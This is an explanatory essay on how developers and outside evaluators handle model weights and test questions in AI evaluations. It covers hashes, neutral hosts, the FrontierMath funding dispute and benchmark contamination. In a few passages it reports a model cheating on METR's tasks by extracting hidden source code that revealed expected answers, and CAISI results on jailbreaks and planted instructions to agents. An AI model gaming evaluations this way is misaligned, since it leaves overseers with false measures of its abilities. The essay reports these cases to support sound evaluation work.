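# Custody of models and test questions in third-party AI evaluations

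## What each side holds and what each fears

A third-party AI evaluation is a test of an AI model by an organisation other than the company that trained it. The company, called the developer, holds the model. The outside organisation, called the evaluator, holds the test and may be a government institute, a non-profit or a private firm. Neither can produce a result alone, but each has reasons not to give the other what it holds. The arrangements between them concern custody, which means control over an item and responsibility for showing what happened to it.

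A trained model is stored as files of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and running the model means doing arithmetic with them on a user's input. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the US government's readiness for AI threats, quotes security researchers who say the weights deserve special protection because they condense the computing power, data and algorithmic work of training into one object, and because a thief could in some cases use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Developers save the weights many times during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. One product name can cover several checkpoints, some with safeguards and some without.

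A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can give serious help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks. The test items are the questions or tasks, with their answer keys and scoring rules. In the United States, much of this work goes through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because a model that refuses a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, first published in 2024, lists the fields at issue: nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity,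 critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

### Why the questions can be dangerous

Leaked weapons questions could harm people, whereas a leaked question from a school-level mathematics benchmark harms only the benchmark. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) discusses a private set of 33 questions that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used on Claude Opus 4. The set covers biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". With its answer key, such a set is a short manual checked by experts. Even without the answers, a reader could learn from the choice of questions which steps specialists consider difficult.

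Developers and test-writers publish samples of their test questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a 2025 brief from the large developers' industry body, recommends publishing one example question per benchmark with hazardous details, such as the name of the virus, removed. It also recommends sharing private datasets only with developers, evaluators or national-security bodies that need them for a decision. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, releases two paired examples and restricts access to the full set of 107.

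When evaluations concern nuclear weapons, secrecy rules already bind one of the parties. In 2024 Anthropic began testing its models with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the American nuclear stockpile. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic and NNSA later built a filter to spot worrying nuclear conversations. Anthropic explained in 2025 that NNSA, which could not freely share what it knew, wrote a list of risk indicators at a classification level it could share. Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, and NNSA checked whether the filter had labelled them correctly. The synthetic prompts did not expose all of the filter's errors. It caught 94.8% of the weapons queries among them and raised no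 false alarms, but in real use it flagged harmless conversations about news from the Middle East.

### What the developer fears

A developer's first fear is theft of the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, so the fear is based more on how large the loss would be than on how often thefts happen. A thief could remove the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, and the developer could not patch those copies.

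Every outside party with privileged access gives intruders another possible route to the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, relays a report that unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos in April 2026 through a third-party vendor's environment. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected partners. The intruders were able to use the model, which is a lesser loss than theft of the model file. The vendor was not described as an evaluator, but an evaluator is in much the same position.

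Even if the file stays safe, a developer can also lose a good deal through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of the developer's model. US agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). An evaluator who puts thousands of questions to an unreleased model collects the same kind of material, though in smaller amounts.

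Developers also have methods to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list what a developer has reason to keep private besides the weights: the model's internal structure, the training techniques, the training data, the way the system samples its answers, and the workings of its safeguards. Even modest access can reveal some of this. Evaluators like to see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, because they can then score it precisely without asking the same question many times. But an outsider can also use these probabilities to work out parts of the model's hidden structure.

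Finally, the developer fears that a finding will be wrong or will become public too early. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, got very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it treated cheating. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. When METR (2026) counted cheating as failure, the model's estimated "time horizon" (the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time) was about 11.3 hours. The estimate was 71 hours when METR discarded the cheating runs, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust, but any one of them, quoted alone, could influence customers or regulators. A correct finding can also do harm if it describes a working way to get dangerous help from a model, and the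 Frontier Model Forum advises withholding such a finding until the developer has fixed the flaw.

### What the evaluator fears

An evaluator's test questions lose their value once a developer can train on them, and hazardous questions can do harm whoever holds them. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release, describes its safeguards in *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*. It withholds solutions and scoring information from developers, reports only summary statistics so that nobody can tune a model to particular tasks, and shares some tasks with no outside body.

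Test methods can need protection as much as test questions do. Bucknall and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars detected the official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed and other signs, and changed how the engine ran during the test. They add that an AI developer would hardly need such a detector, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and the model never leaves its control.

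That control creates the evaluator's second worry, model substitution. The developer could answer the test with a different model from the one it names, or later release a different one. It has a motive to do so, since the version that sells best may not get the best test results.

The third worry is that results will not be made public. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require assessors to submit publications for written approval and define the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. One excerpt exempts results obtained from publicly available versions. The restriction is therefore strictest before release, when a warning would be most useful, and a version without safeguards may never be released. OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. This matches METR's experience with GPT-5.6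 Sol, where METR changed no conclusions in response to the review. But METR also told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that they should not treat the exercise as formal oversight. SecureBio's policy is that developers may not redact results to hide poor performance. If a contract like OpenAI's conflicted with a policy like SecureBio's, the contract would presumably take precedence unless the evaluator had negotiated an exception.

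### Where the two sets of interests collide

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict in set notation. P(M) is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R(E) is the information that the evaluator requires. A privacy problem exists when the two sets overlap (P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅). One also exists when P(E), the information that the evaluator wants to keep private, overlaps with R(M), the information that the owner requires. When both pairs overlap, the parties have a mutual privacy problem.

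The second overlap exists because a developer needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds and handling the model securely. The developer has no direct need to read the test items, but the natural way to get that assurance is to watch what the evaluator does, which exposes the items.

One may object that evaluators should keep fewer secrets, because outsiders cannot judge a test they cannot see and developers can often help improve it. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. The objection has some force, because an evaluator who gets poor performance out of a dangerous model will report falsely reassuring results. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can give the evaluator more access and information about the model without seeing the test, though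 the evaluator would have to rediscover some of what the developer already knows. They add that an accreditation body could vouch for the quality of evaluators. I find the reply mostly persuasive for test items but less so for methods, because developers need to know roughly what the evaluator is trying to do before they can advise on how to get the best out of a model.

To run a test, something has to move.

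| What moves | The developer's exposure | The evaluator's exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The weights go to the evaluator | Whoever controls the evaluator's machines can copy the weights | The items stay at home, but the developer chooses which checkpoint to send |
| The items go to the developer | The weights stay at home, but the answers leave | The developer can record the items and chooses which model answers |
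| The evaluator goes to the developer | Visiting staff see internal systems and methods | The test runs on the developer's machines and on its terms |
| Both assets go to a place neither controls | The weights are as safe as the host | The items are as safe as the same host |

Bucknall and colleagues found that the second arrangement, in which evaluators send their questions over the internet to a model on the developer's servers, is the usual one. Since the agreements are voluntary, a developer who dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to take part. The host in the last row might be a trusted organisation or a piece of sealed hardware. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial of the hardware version by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which used a public model and a public biology dataset in place of confidential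 ones.

### Hashes and commitments

Whichever asset moves, its owner will want to know that it arrived and stayed unaltered. The basic tool for this is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size, from a single letter to a terabyte of weights, into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to recover a file from its hash except by guessing.

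A commitment uses a hash to fix a secret before revealing it. Suppose an evaluator has a single multiple-choice question whose correct answer is c, and wants to be able to prove later that it did not change the answer key after seeing the model's reply. It could publish the hash of "c" before the test and reveal the letter afterwards, when anyone could recompute the hash and compare. But there are only four possible answers, and the developer can hash all of them:

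| Answer | SHA-256 hash, first eight characters |
|---|---|
| a | ca978112 |
| b | 3e23e816 |
| c | 2e7d2c03 |
| d | 18ac3e73 |

The evaluator has published a string beginning 2e7d2c03, so the developer reads off the answer at once.

To prevent this, the evaluator joins a secret, random 256-bit value to the letter and publishes the hash of the result. To test the guess "c", the developer would now have to try every possible random value, and there are about 10^77. After the test, the evaluator reveals both the letter and the random value, and anyone can check the hash. The evaluator can't falsely claim that the answer was "b", because it would need another random value that gives the same hash when joined to "b", and nobody knows how to find one.

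Without this step, an answer key, a pass mark or a yes-or-no verdict is easy to guess, though a long file of original questions is still hard. Nobody will guess a file of weights either, but someone who already has a stolen copy can use a plain hash to confirm that it is genuine. A hash of a checkpoint identifies the file but doesn't show that the answers to a test came from it. Showing that requires further evidence, such as attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running.

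### Altered files and copied files

A hash provides tamper evidence, meaning that it reveals changes to a file afterwards but doesn't prevent them. It can't reveal copying. Suppose a developer lends an evaluator a file of weights on Monday, gets it back on Friday, and finds that the hash matches. The developer now knows that the file is the same, but not whether somebody copied it on Wednesday, because reading a file leaves it unchanged and the copy has the same hash as the original.

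Physical evidence is easier to track than files. A stolen blood sample leaves a gap on the shelf, and even when a laboratory divides a specimen into a split sample, there are only two bottles to watch. Unlike a file, a bottle can also carry a seal that shows whether it has been opened, as well as whether it has been tampered with.

The usual supplement is a chain of custody, a dated record of everyone who held an item and what they did with it. For files, the computer can keep much of this record automatically, and hashes can reveal later edits to it. But a log covers only access through the system that keeps it, so an administrator who reads the disk another way leaves no entry.

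Evaluators have indirect ways to notice a leak. SecureBio puts canary strings, distinctive sequences of characters, into its evaluations and looks for tasks that have become public. It also compares a model's scores on shared tasks with the model's scores on tasks SecureBio has never shared, since a gap may mean that the model has seen the shared ones. Both methods work only after a leak, and only if whoever took the tasks posts them or trains a model on them.

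Integrity and secrecy therefore need separate safeguards. To protect integrity, the parties can publish a hash of the file before the test and check the file against it afterwards. This takes almost no effort, and if the check fails, they can reload the correct file and run the test again. Secrecy depends on limiting who can read the file, through isolated machines, encryption, short lists of authorised people, and contracts with penalties. A failure of secrecy is much harder to repair. The evaluator can promise to delete the weights and the developer to delete the questions, but a hash cannot prove that they did.

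## Handing the weights to the evaluator or to a neutral host

An evaluator that holds the weights can run the test on its own machines. Its questions never reach the developer, so it can reuse them on the next model. It can hash the weights file and state exactly which checkpoint it tested. If someone disputes a score, it can load the same file and repeat the test, even if the developer has since changed or withdrawn the product.

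Some tests are also impossible without the weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) mentions several, including activation probing and steering. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a question. An evaluator can probe them, which means reading them to look for things such as signs that the model has recognised a test, or steer the model by changing them partway through to see how the answer changes. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, perhaps to remove its habit of refusing dangerous requests.

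### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their weights, so evaluators can test these "open-weight" models without anyone's permission. CAISI has tested several from China. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. It sent no questions to Z.ai, the Beijing company that made the model. The American models in the comparison could not be downloaded, so CAISI tested them through an API, which sends questions to a model on someone else's servers.

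CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally instead of using the company's API. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get round safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.

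Results like these apply to the downloaded weights, and a company's own service may add filters. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI warned that tests through an API might give different results, especially on safeguards. It tested the safeguards of the American models with the developers' extra filters on, and those of the Chinese models with no filters added. The comparison is relevant to a business that wants to host GLM-5.2 itself, but less so to someone using Z.ai's app.

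Private questions made the most difference with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind. One of the nine was PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting command-line programs in a different programming language. Its scores can be set beside those on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair:

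| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench, which is public, and by 34 on PortBench, which is private. The larger gap on PortBench could mean that DeepSeek trained on the public questions, or that PortBench separates strong models from weaker ones better than SWE-Bench does. Two other results fit the second explanation. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, has almost the same pair of scores as DeepSeek, and DeepSeek also did badly on a public set of hacking puzzles, with an estimated 32% against GPT-5.5's 71%. Because CAISI had custody of DeepSeek's weights, DeepSeek could not have learned the PortBench tasks from CAISI's testing. The American developers had more opportunity to learn them, because CAISI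 sent the tasks to their models through an API, although it could presumably keep back the hidden test cases it uses for grading.

DeepSeek cannot check a score on questions it has never seen. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), an early design for testing with private questions, notes that others must trust whoever hosts the model to run the evaluation correctly. CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks in advance. To rule out a faulty set-up, it also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test. That check guards well against incompetence but hardly at all against bias, which is a reasonable worry because the US Commerce Secretary greeted the 2025 evaluation with the words "American AI dominates". Outsiders can rerun the public benchmarks on the same weights, but for PortBench they must rely on CAISI's report.

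An evaluator can have the right file and still run it badly. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in a 16-bit version and a compressed 8-bit version, and CAISI chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve it to users. Both files are called GLM-5.2, but they have different hashes. On mathematics tests, scores fell by 5 to 10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of writing software exploits, while a joint British and American report later the same month put it at 24%. To repeat a result exactly, an evaluator therefore has to preserve the prompts, the software and the computing budget along with the weights.

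Evaluators who rely on downloads must also wait for the release. The joint report on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, came out four days before Moonshot's own deadline for publishing the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). "Due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", the two institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and was less certain than their estimates for other models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. An evaluator who downloads the weights after release can still warn the public, but nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

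### Proprietary weights on a government computer

The best-documented transfer of a leading American developer's weights to a government site was to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer there. In May, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI representatives arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of its o3 model. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the internet. By late August Venado was on a classified network, where scientists from Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, could use the model.

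The installation was for research. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed the study of ageing plutonium and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats" among the planned uses. The second is close to safety work, but neither party presented the installation as a test of o3. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes the company's work with Los Alamos on whether models could help someone make a biological weapon as a separate, earlier collaboration. It also says that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would consult on safety and promises a "careful and selective review of use cases". OpenAI thus kept some say over what happened to the model after delivery.

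The Los Alamos case shows that a developer will let weights leave its premises if the host has strong enough security and a use the developer wants to support, but not that it would do the same for an examiner. Although NNSA examined Claude's dangers in a top secret environment, a model can run there without the government's testers having a copy of the weights.

Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights in order to protect a benchmark. They would probably have heard of a case, since they include staff of Google, Singapore's AI safety institute and several evaluation organisations. They also had a reason to stress the gap, because their paper presents a pilot of sealed hardware meant to fill it. Their statement covers only access given to protect a benchmark. They add that many evaluators do receive direct access to weights for certain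 high-stakes tests, though mostly evaluators with close ties to the developer, such as people working as its employees.

### What a developer risks by lending a copy

Trask and colleagues write that developers refuse to share their models' weights because the weights contain investment and intellectual property and could be put to dangerous use. The risk of dangerous use matters most in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the developer may be sharing a version without safeguards.

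In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers the weights of its new language model, LLaMA, and the full set soon leaked onto BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, cite the case as an accidental exposure made worse by inadequate protection. The leak is a better argument against handing out many copies than against lending one. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of leaking the file in a given year, the yearly risk of a leak is 1% with one holder and 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, with a hundred.

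Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. It draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, and covers closed models and non-government evaluators. They sort access into three levels, which they take from earlier work by Charnock and others:

- AL1, or black-box access, lets the evaluator put questions to the model and read its answers, with basic documentation.
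- AL2, or grey-box access, adds partial views of the model's internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words, and often the ability to fine-tune it.
- AL3, or white-box access, covers the weights, activations, architecture and training data, with full documentation of how the developer built the model.

They then rate the security risks of each kind of access. Three of their risk categories bear most directly on custody:

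| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send questions | Medium | Not applicable | Low |
| Read the internals | High | Not applicable | High |
| Change the internals | Medium | High | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings, which are expert judgements, indicative. They consider the power to change a model the riskiest kind of access overall, because an intruder could plant a hidden flaw or remove safeguards. That is right if the evaluator works on the copy that customers use. The risk is much smaller if the evaluator has a separate copy, because changes to it don't reach customers and the developer can check its own file against the original hash. The main dangers of lending weights are theft and accidental exposure.

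Developers therefore have good reason to refuse to send weights to a small non-profit with ordinary office security. Their objection is weaker against a host like Los Alamos, which OpenAI has already trusted with o3. Cost is another obstacle. A model of a trillion numbers stored at 8 bits each fills a terabyte, so an evaluator would need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it. The evaluator would also need the developer's software for running the model, which can also reveal trade secrets. When Google prepared a model for the pilot that Trask and colleagues describe, it found that removing all the proprietary code would take too much engineering work.

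Evaluators can get some of the benefits of holding the weights without a transfer. At AL2, a developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators fine-tune it and view selected activations there. To prevent theft, Hurel and colleagues recommend "no-export environments", where an evaluator can work with a model but can't take it away, along with sealed hardware, security screening of staff, session logs and contracts that require data to be destroyed. They also want passwords and other credentials to expire automatically when the evaluation ends. They propose common standards and forums for developers and evaluators, but no shared building or computing centre.

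These controls mostly protect the developer. All seven risk categories in the framework concern the model, information about it, or access to it, and none covers an evaluator's questions leaking to the developer. Hurel and colleagues also make the developer responsible for the technical controls. If the developer builds and runs the no-export environment, the evaluator has to put its questions on the developer's machines, where the session logs meant to detect theft could record the questions.

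### A neutral host

The two sides could instead give the model and the questions to a third party. *TRUCE*, a 2024 paper by Rajore and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research India, lists this option among the existing ways to test a model on private questions. Once the two owners agree to a test, the platform issues a certificate for that test alone, which the parties use to identify each other and encrypt what they send. The model and the questions then go to a single machine run by the host, which puts the questions to the model, compares the answers with the key and publishes the score.

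The method is fast because the host works on unencrypted files. Rajore and colleagues tested Llama 2, a small open-weight model, on 5,153 items. Each item took about 0.053 seconds, and the whole set took about four and a half minutes.

The developer and the evaluator don't have to trust each other with their secrets, but both have to trust the host. Rajore and colleagues rely on it to keep the model private and to keep the questions from contaminating the model. The host must also run the files it received, report the true score and delete everything afterwards. An intruder who broke into the host during a biological weapons test could steal both a model stripped of its safeguards and an expert-checked set of questions and answers. The same loss would be possible if the developer lent the weights directly to the evaluator, which already has the questions. Using a host is therefore better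 for the developer only if the host guards files better than the evaluator does.

A host could also help settle disputes. It can record the hashes of both files on arrival and, if it keeps the files for a time, repeat a contested test without asking either side to resubmit them. However, keeping the files longer gives thieves more time to steal them. The host also cannot tell whether the developer sent the model it plans to release. Someone would have to compare the recorded hash with the hash of the file later in use, which is on the developer's servers.

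A national weapons laboratory is the most plausible neutral host, at least in the United States. It can guard valuable files, and its staff are cleared to read questions about nuclear weapons. But it is neutral only if both parties trust the government. An American developer and an American non-profit might accept Los Alamos, while a Chinese developer with unpublished weights almost certainly would not.

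## Sending the questions to the developer

An evaluator that cannot get the weights usually sends its questions to the developer's API. This protects the weights and spares the evaluator the cost of special chips, but the developer receives every question.

Encryption protects test questions from eavesdroppers in transit, but the developer still receives them in plain text, as Trask and colleagues point out, because its server has to decrypt them before the model can process them. The questions may then pass through software that distributes work between machines, screens for misuse or logs errors, and any of these programs can save a copy. Hiding the questions from the developer would require processing them on a machine that the developer can't inspect, such as a secure enclave.

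The evaluator can withhold the answer key and scoring rules, which aren't needed to run the test, but this gives only limited protection. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, and a developer with specialists on staff can work out which one it is. If the task is to break into a practice network, the developer sees the model's whole attempt, including the steps that worked.

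A developer can benefit from test questions even if its model never memorises one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A company that serves its own model to the Arena can collect all the questions the model receives. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data, then scored them on ArenaHard, a separate test made of similar questions. The model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, while the one trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9%, though it improved little on other kinds of task. A model would learn less from an evaluator's few hundred questions, but the developer could still use them to see what the next test will look like.

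### What zero-logging terms and contracts secure

Under zero-logging terms, a developer promises that once it has returned the model's answers, it will not store them or the evaluator's questions. If the developer keeps the promise, there is no file for an intruder to steal or for a training team to use later by accident. But the evaluator can't check whether the developer stored the questions, because the answers look the same either way.

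A developer that screens its traffic for misuse has good reason to keep the prompts its filters flag, even if it agrees not to keep others. Those filters look for questions about biological weapons, among other things. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the retention terms cover flagged prompts, fault reports and backups as well as ordinary logs.

A contract can forbid the developer from training on the questions and set a penalty for doing so. Trask and colleagues accept that contracts and zero-logging have long kept outside test questions confidential, but warn that both rely on trust and may not stop an accidental leak. They are right about accidents, because a penalty discourages deliberate cheating more than carelessness. The evaluator can also claim the penalty only after discovering the breach.

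A ban on training on the test questions can also be too narrow. Suppose a developer runs the questions on 20 checkpoints and continues work on the one with the best score. The questions have then influenced the model without entering its training data. A careful contract would restrict every use of the questions beyond producing the agreed answers.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The mathematicians who wrote them had signed non-disclosure agreements. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they were also told not to email about the problems or put them into common online editors. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a FrontierMath score of about 25%. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, dated the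 same day, thanked OpenAI for its support.

OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, apart from a pilot funded by the investor Nat Friedman. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, including OpenAI's competitors.

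The contract also limited what Epoch AI could disclose. Epoch AI asked OpenAI for permission to name it before the November announcement, but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. It didn't explain that OpenAI had the solutions until the following month, after the LessWrong post. Epoch AI had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it told some of them without naming the company.

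Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the post, calling the secrecy towards contributors a mistake. Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had given a "verbal agreement" not to train on the problems, a claim The Decoder repeated in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Readers urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing. One of the contributing mathematicians doubted that this would reassure anyone, because nobody could check whether OpenAI complied, and developers often don't notice what they are training on. Another reader answered that a written promise would at least expose OpenAI to more legal risk if a whistleblower reported a breach.

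Several readers worried more that OpenAI could use FrontierMath to compare successive versions of a model, which a promise not to train on the problems might not cover. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3 in any way, but outsiders had no way to check this.

Epoch AI's best protection was the held-out set, but its staff gave different accounts of it. Besiroglu described a set that OpenAI had not seen and that let Epoch AI verify results independently. Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote that the set was still in development and that Epoch AI had not yet verified the 25% score. When Epoch AI later tested o3, the model scored about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reported Epoch AI's possible explanations: OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power, or a different selection of problems (one version of the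 benchmark had 180, another 290). Since these differences could explain the gap between 25% and 10%, the gap is poor evidence of contamination.

Later models provide a better test because Epoch AI has published their scores separately for the problems it holds out. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest, it has 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the figures for the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro.

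| Model and tier | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, scores in the left-hand column would probably be higher. In Tier 4 they are much lower, and Epoch AI found no evidence of over-fitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro result. That is a fair reading, but the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide a modest benefit from contamination.

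In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems with known solutions, but Epoch AI found that the difference was not statistically significant. With 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other, the 95% margin of error is about 15 points, so the true effect could be anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point boost. Epoch AI could learn more by testing another company's models on the same two groups. If those models showed the same gap, the difficulty of the problems would explain it, but if only OpenAI's models did, contamination would be the more likely explanation.

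Epoch AI has since changed several of its practices. It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now carries a notice that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI took a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, for a later benchmark of unsolved problems, described in *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. It sells access to the programs that check solutions, and has committed to offer that access on uniform terms and never exclusively.

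The unsolved problems also remove much of the risk, because there is no answer key to leak. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* explains that nobody knew a solution to any of its 68 problems as of August 2026, so a model whose training data ended earlier can't have learned one. Once somebody publishes a solution, Epoch AI can exclude that problem when scoring later models. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can't easily use unsolved problems, because checking a model's new method for making a pathogen more dangerous, for example, would mean trying it out.

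Keeping questions private also means that fewer people can find mistakes in them. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the original 350. By September, contamination mattered less for ranking the best models on the hardest tier, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported a score of 98% there.

### How much contamination raises a score

A leaked question doesn't always raise a model's score. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Models that had seen up to 10 copies scored close to those that had seen none, which is almost zero for models this small. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum.

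The largest model had 344 million parameters, or weights, and trained on about 6.9 billion tokens (pieces of words), 20 for each parameter. One copy of MATH has about 1.4 million tokens, or 0.02% of that total. A hundred copies make up about 2%, far more than an accidental leak from an evaluator's API traffic would probably produce.

This gives evaluators only limited reassurance, because larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and a model with a trillion parameters would be about 3,000 times larger than the largest one in the experiment. According to the curves that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted, even a single copy led nearly all the models to assign the official solutions a higher probability than any amount of clean training would have. An evaluator can detect this only if it has access to the probabilities the model gives to each word, which many APIs don't provide.

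When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or altered the numbers, the contaminated models' scores fell back to almost nothing, so those models had memorized the solutions. Rewording questions is therefore a useful check for an evaluator, but it may miss contamination in a stronger model. The small models in the study couldn't do competition mathematics at all, whereas a frontier model trained on a worked solution might well be able to apply the method to the reworded problem.

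Another check is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random. One wrong word can stop a model from reproducing a memorized solution. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models and cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, with the largest drops on long solutions. An evaluator could try this through an API that lets it set the temperature, although uncontaminated models also do somewhat worse when the temperature is raised.

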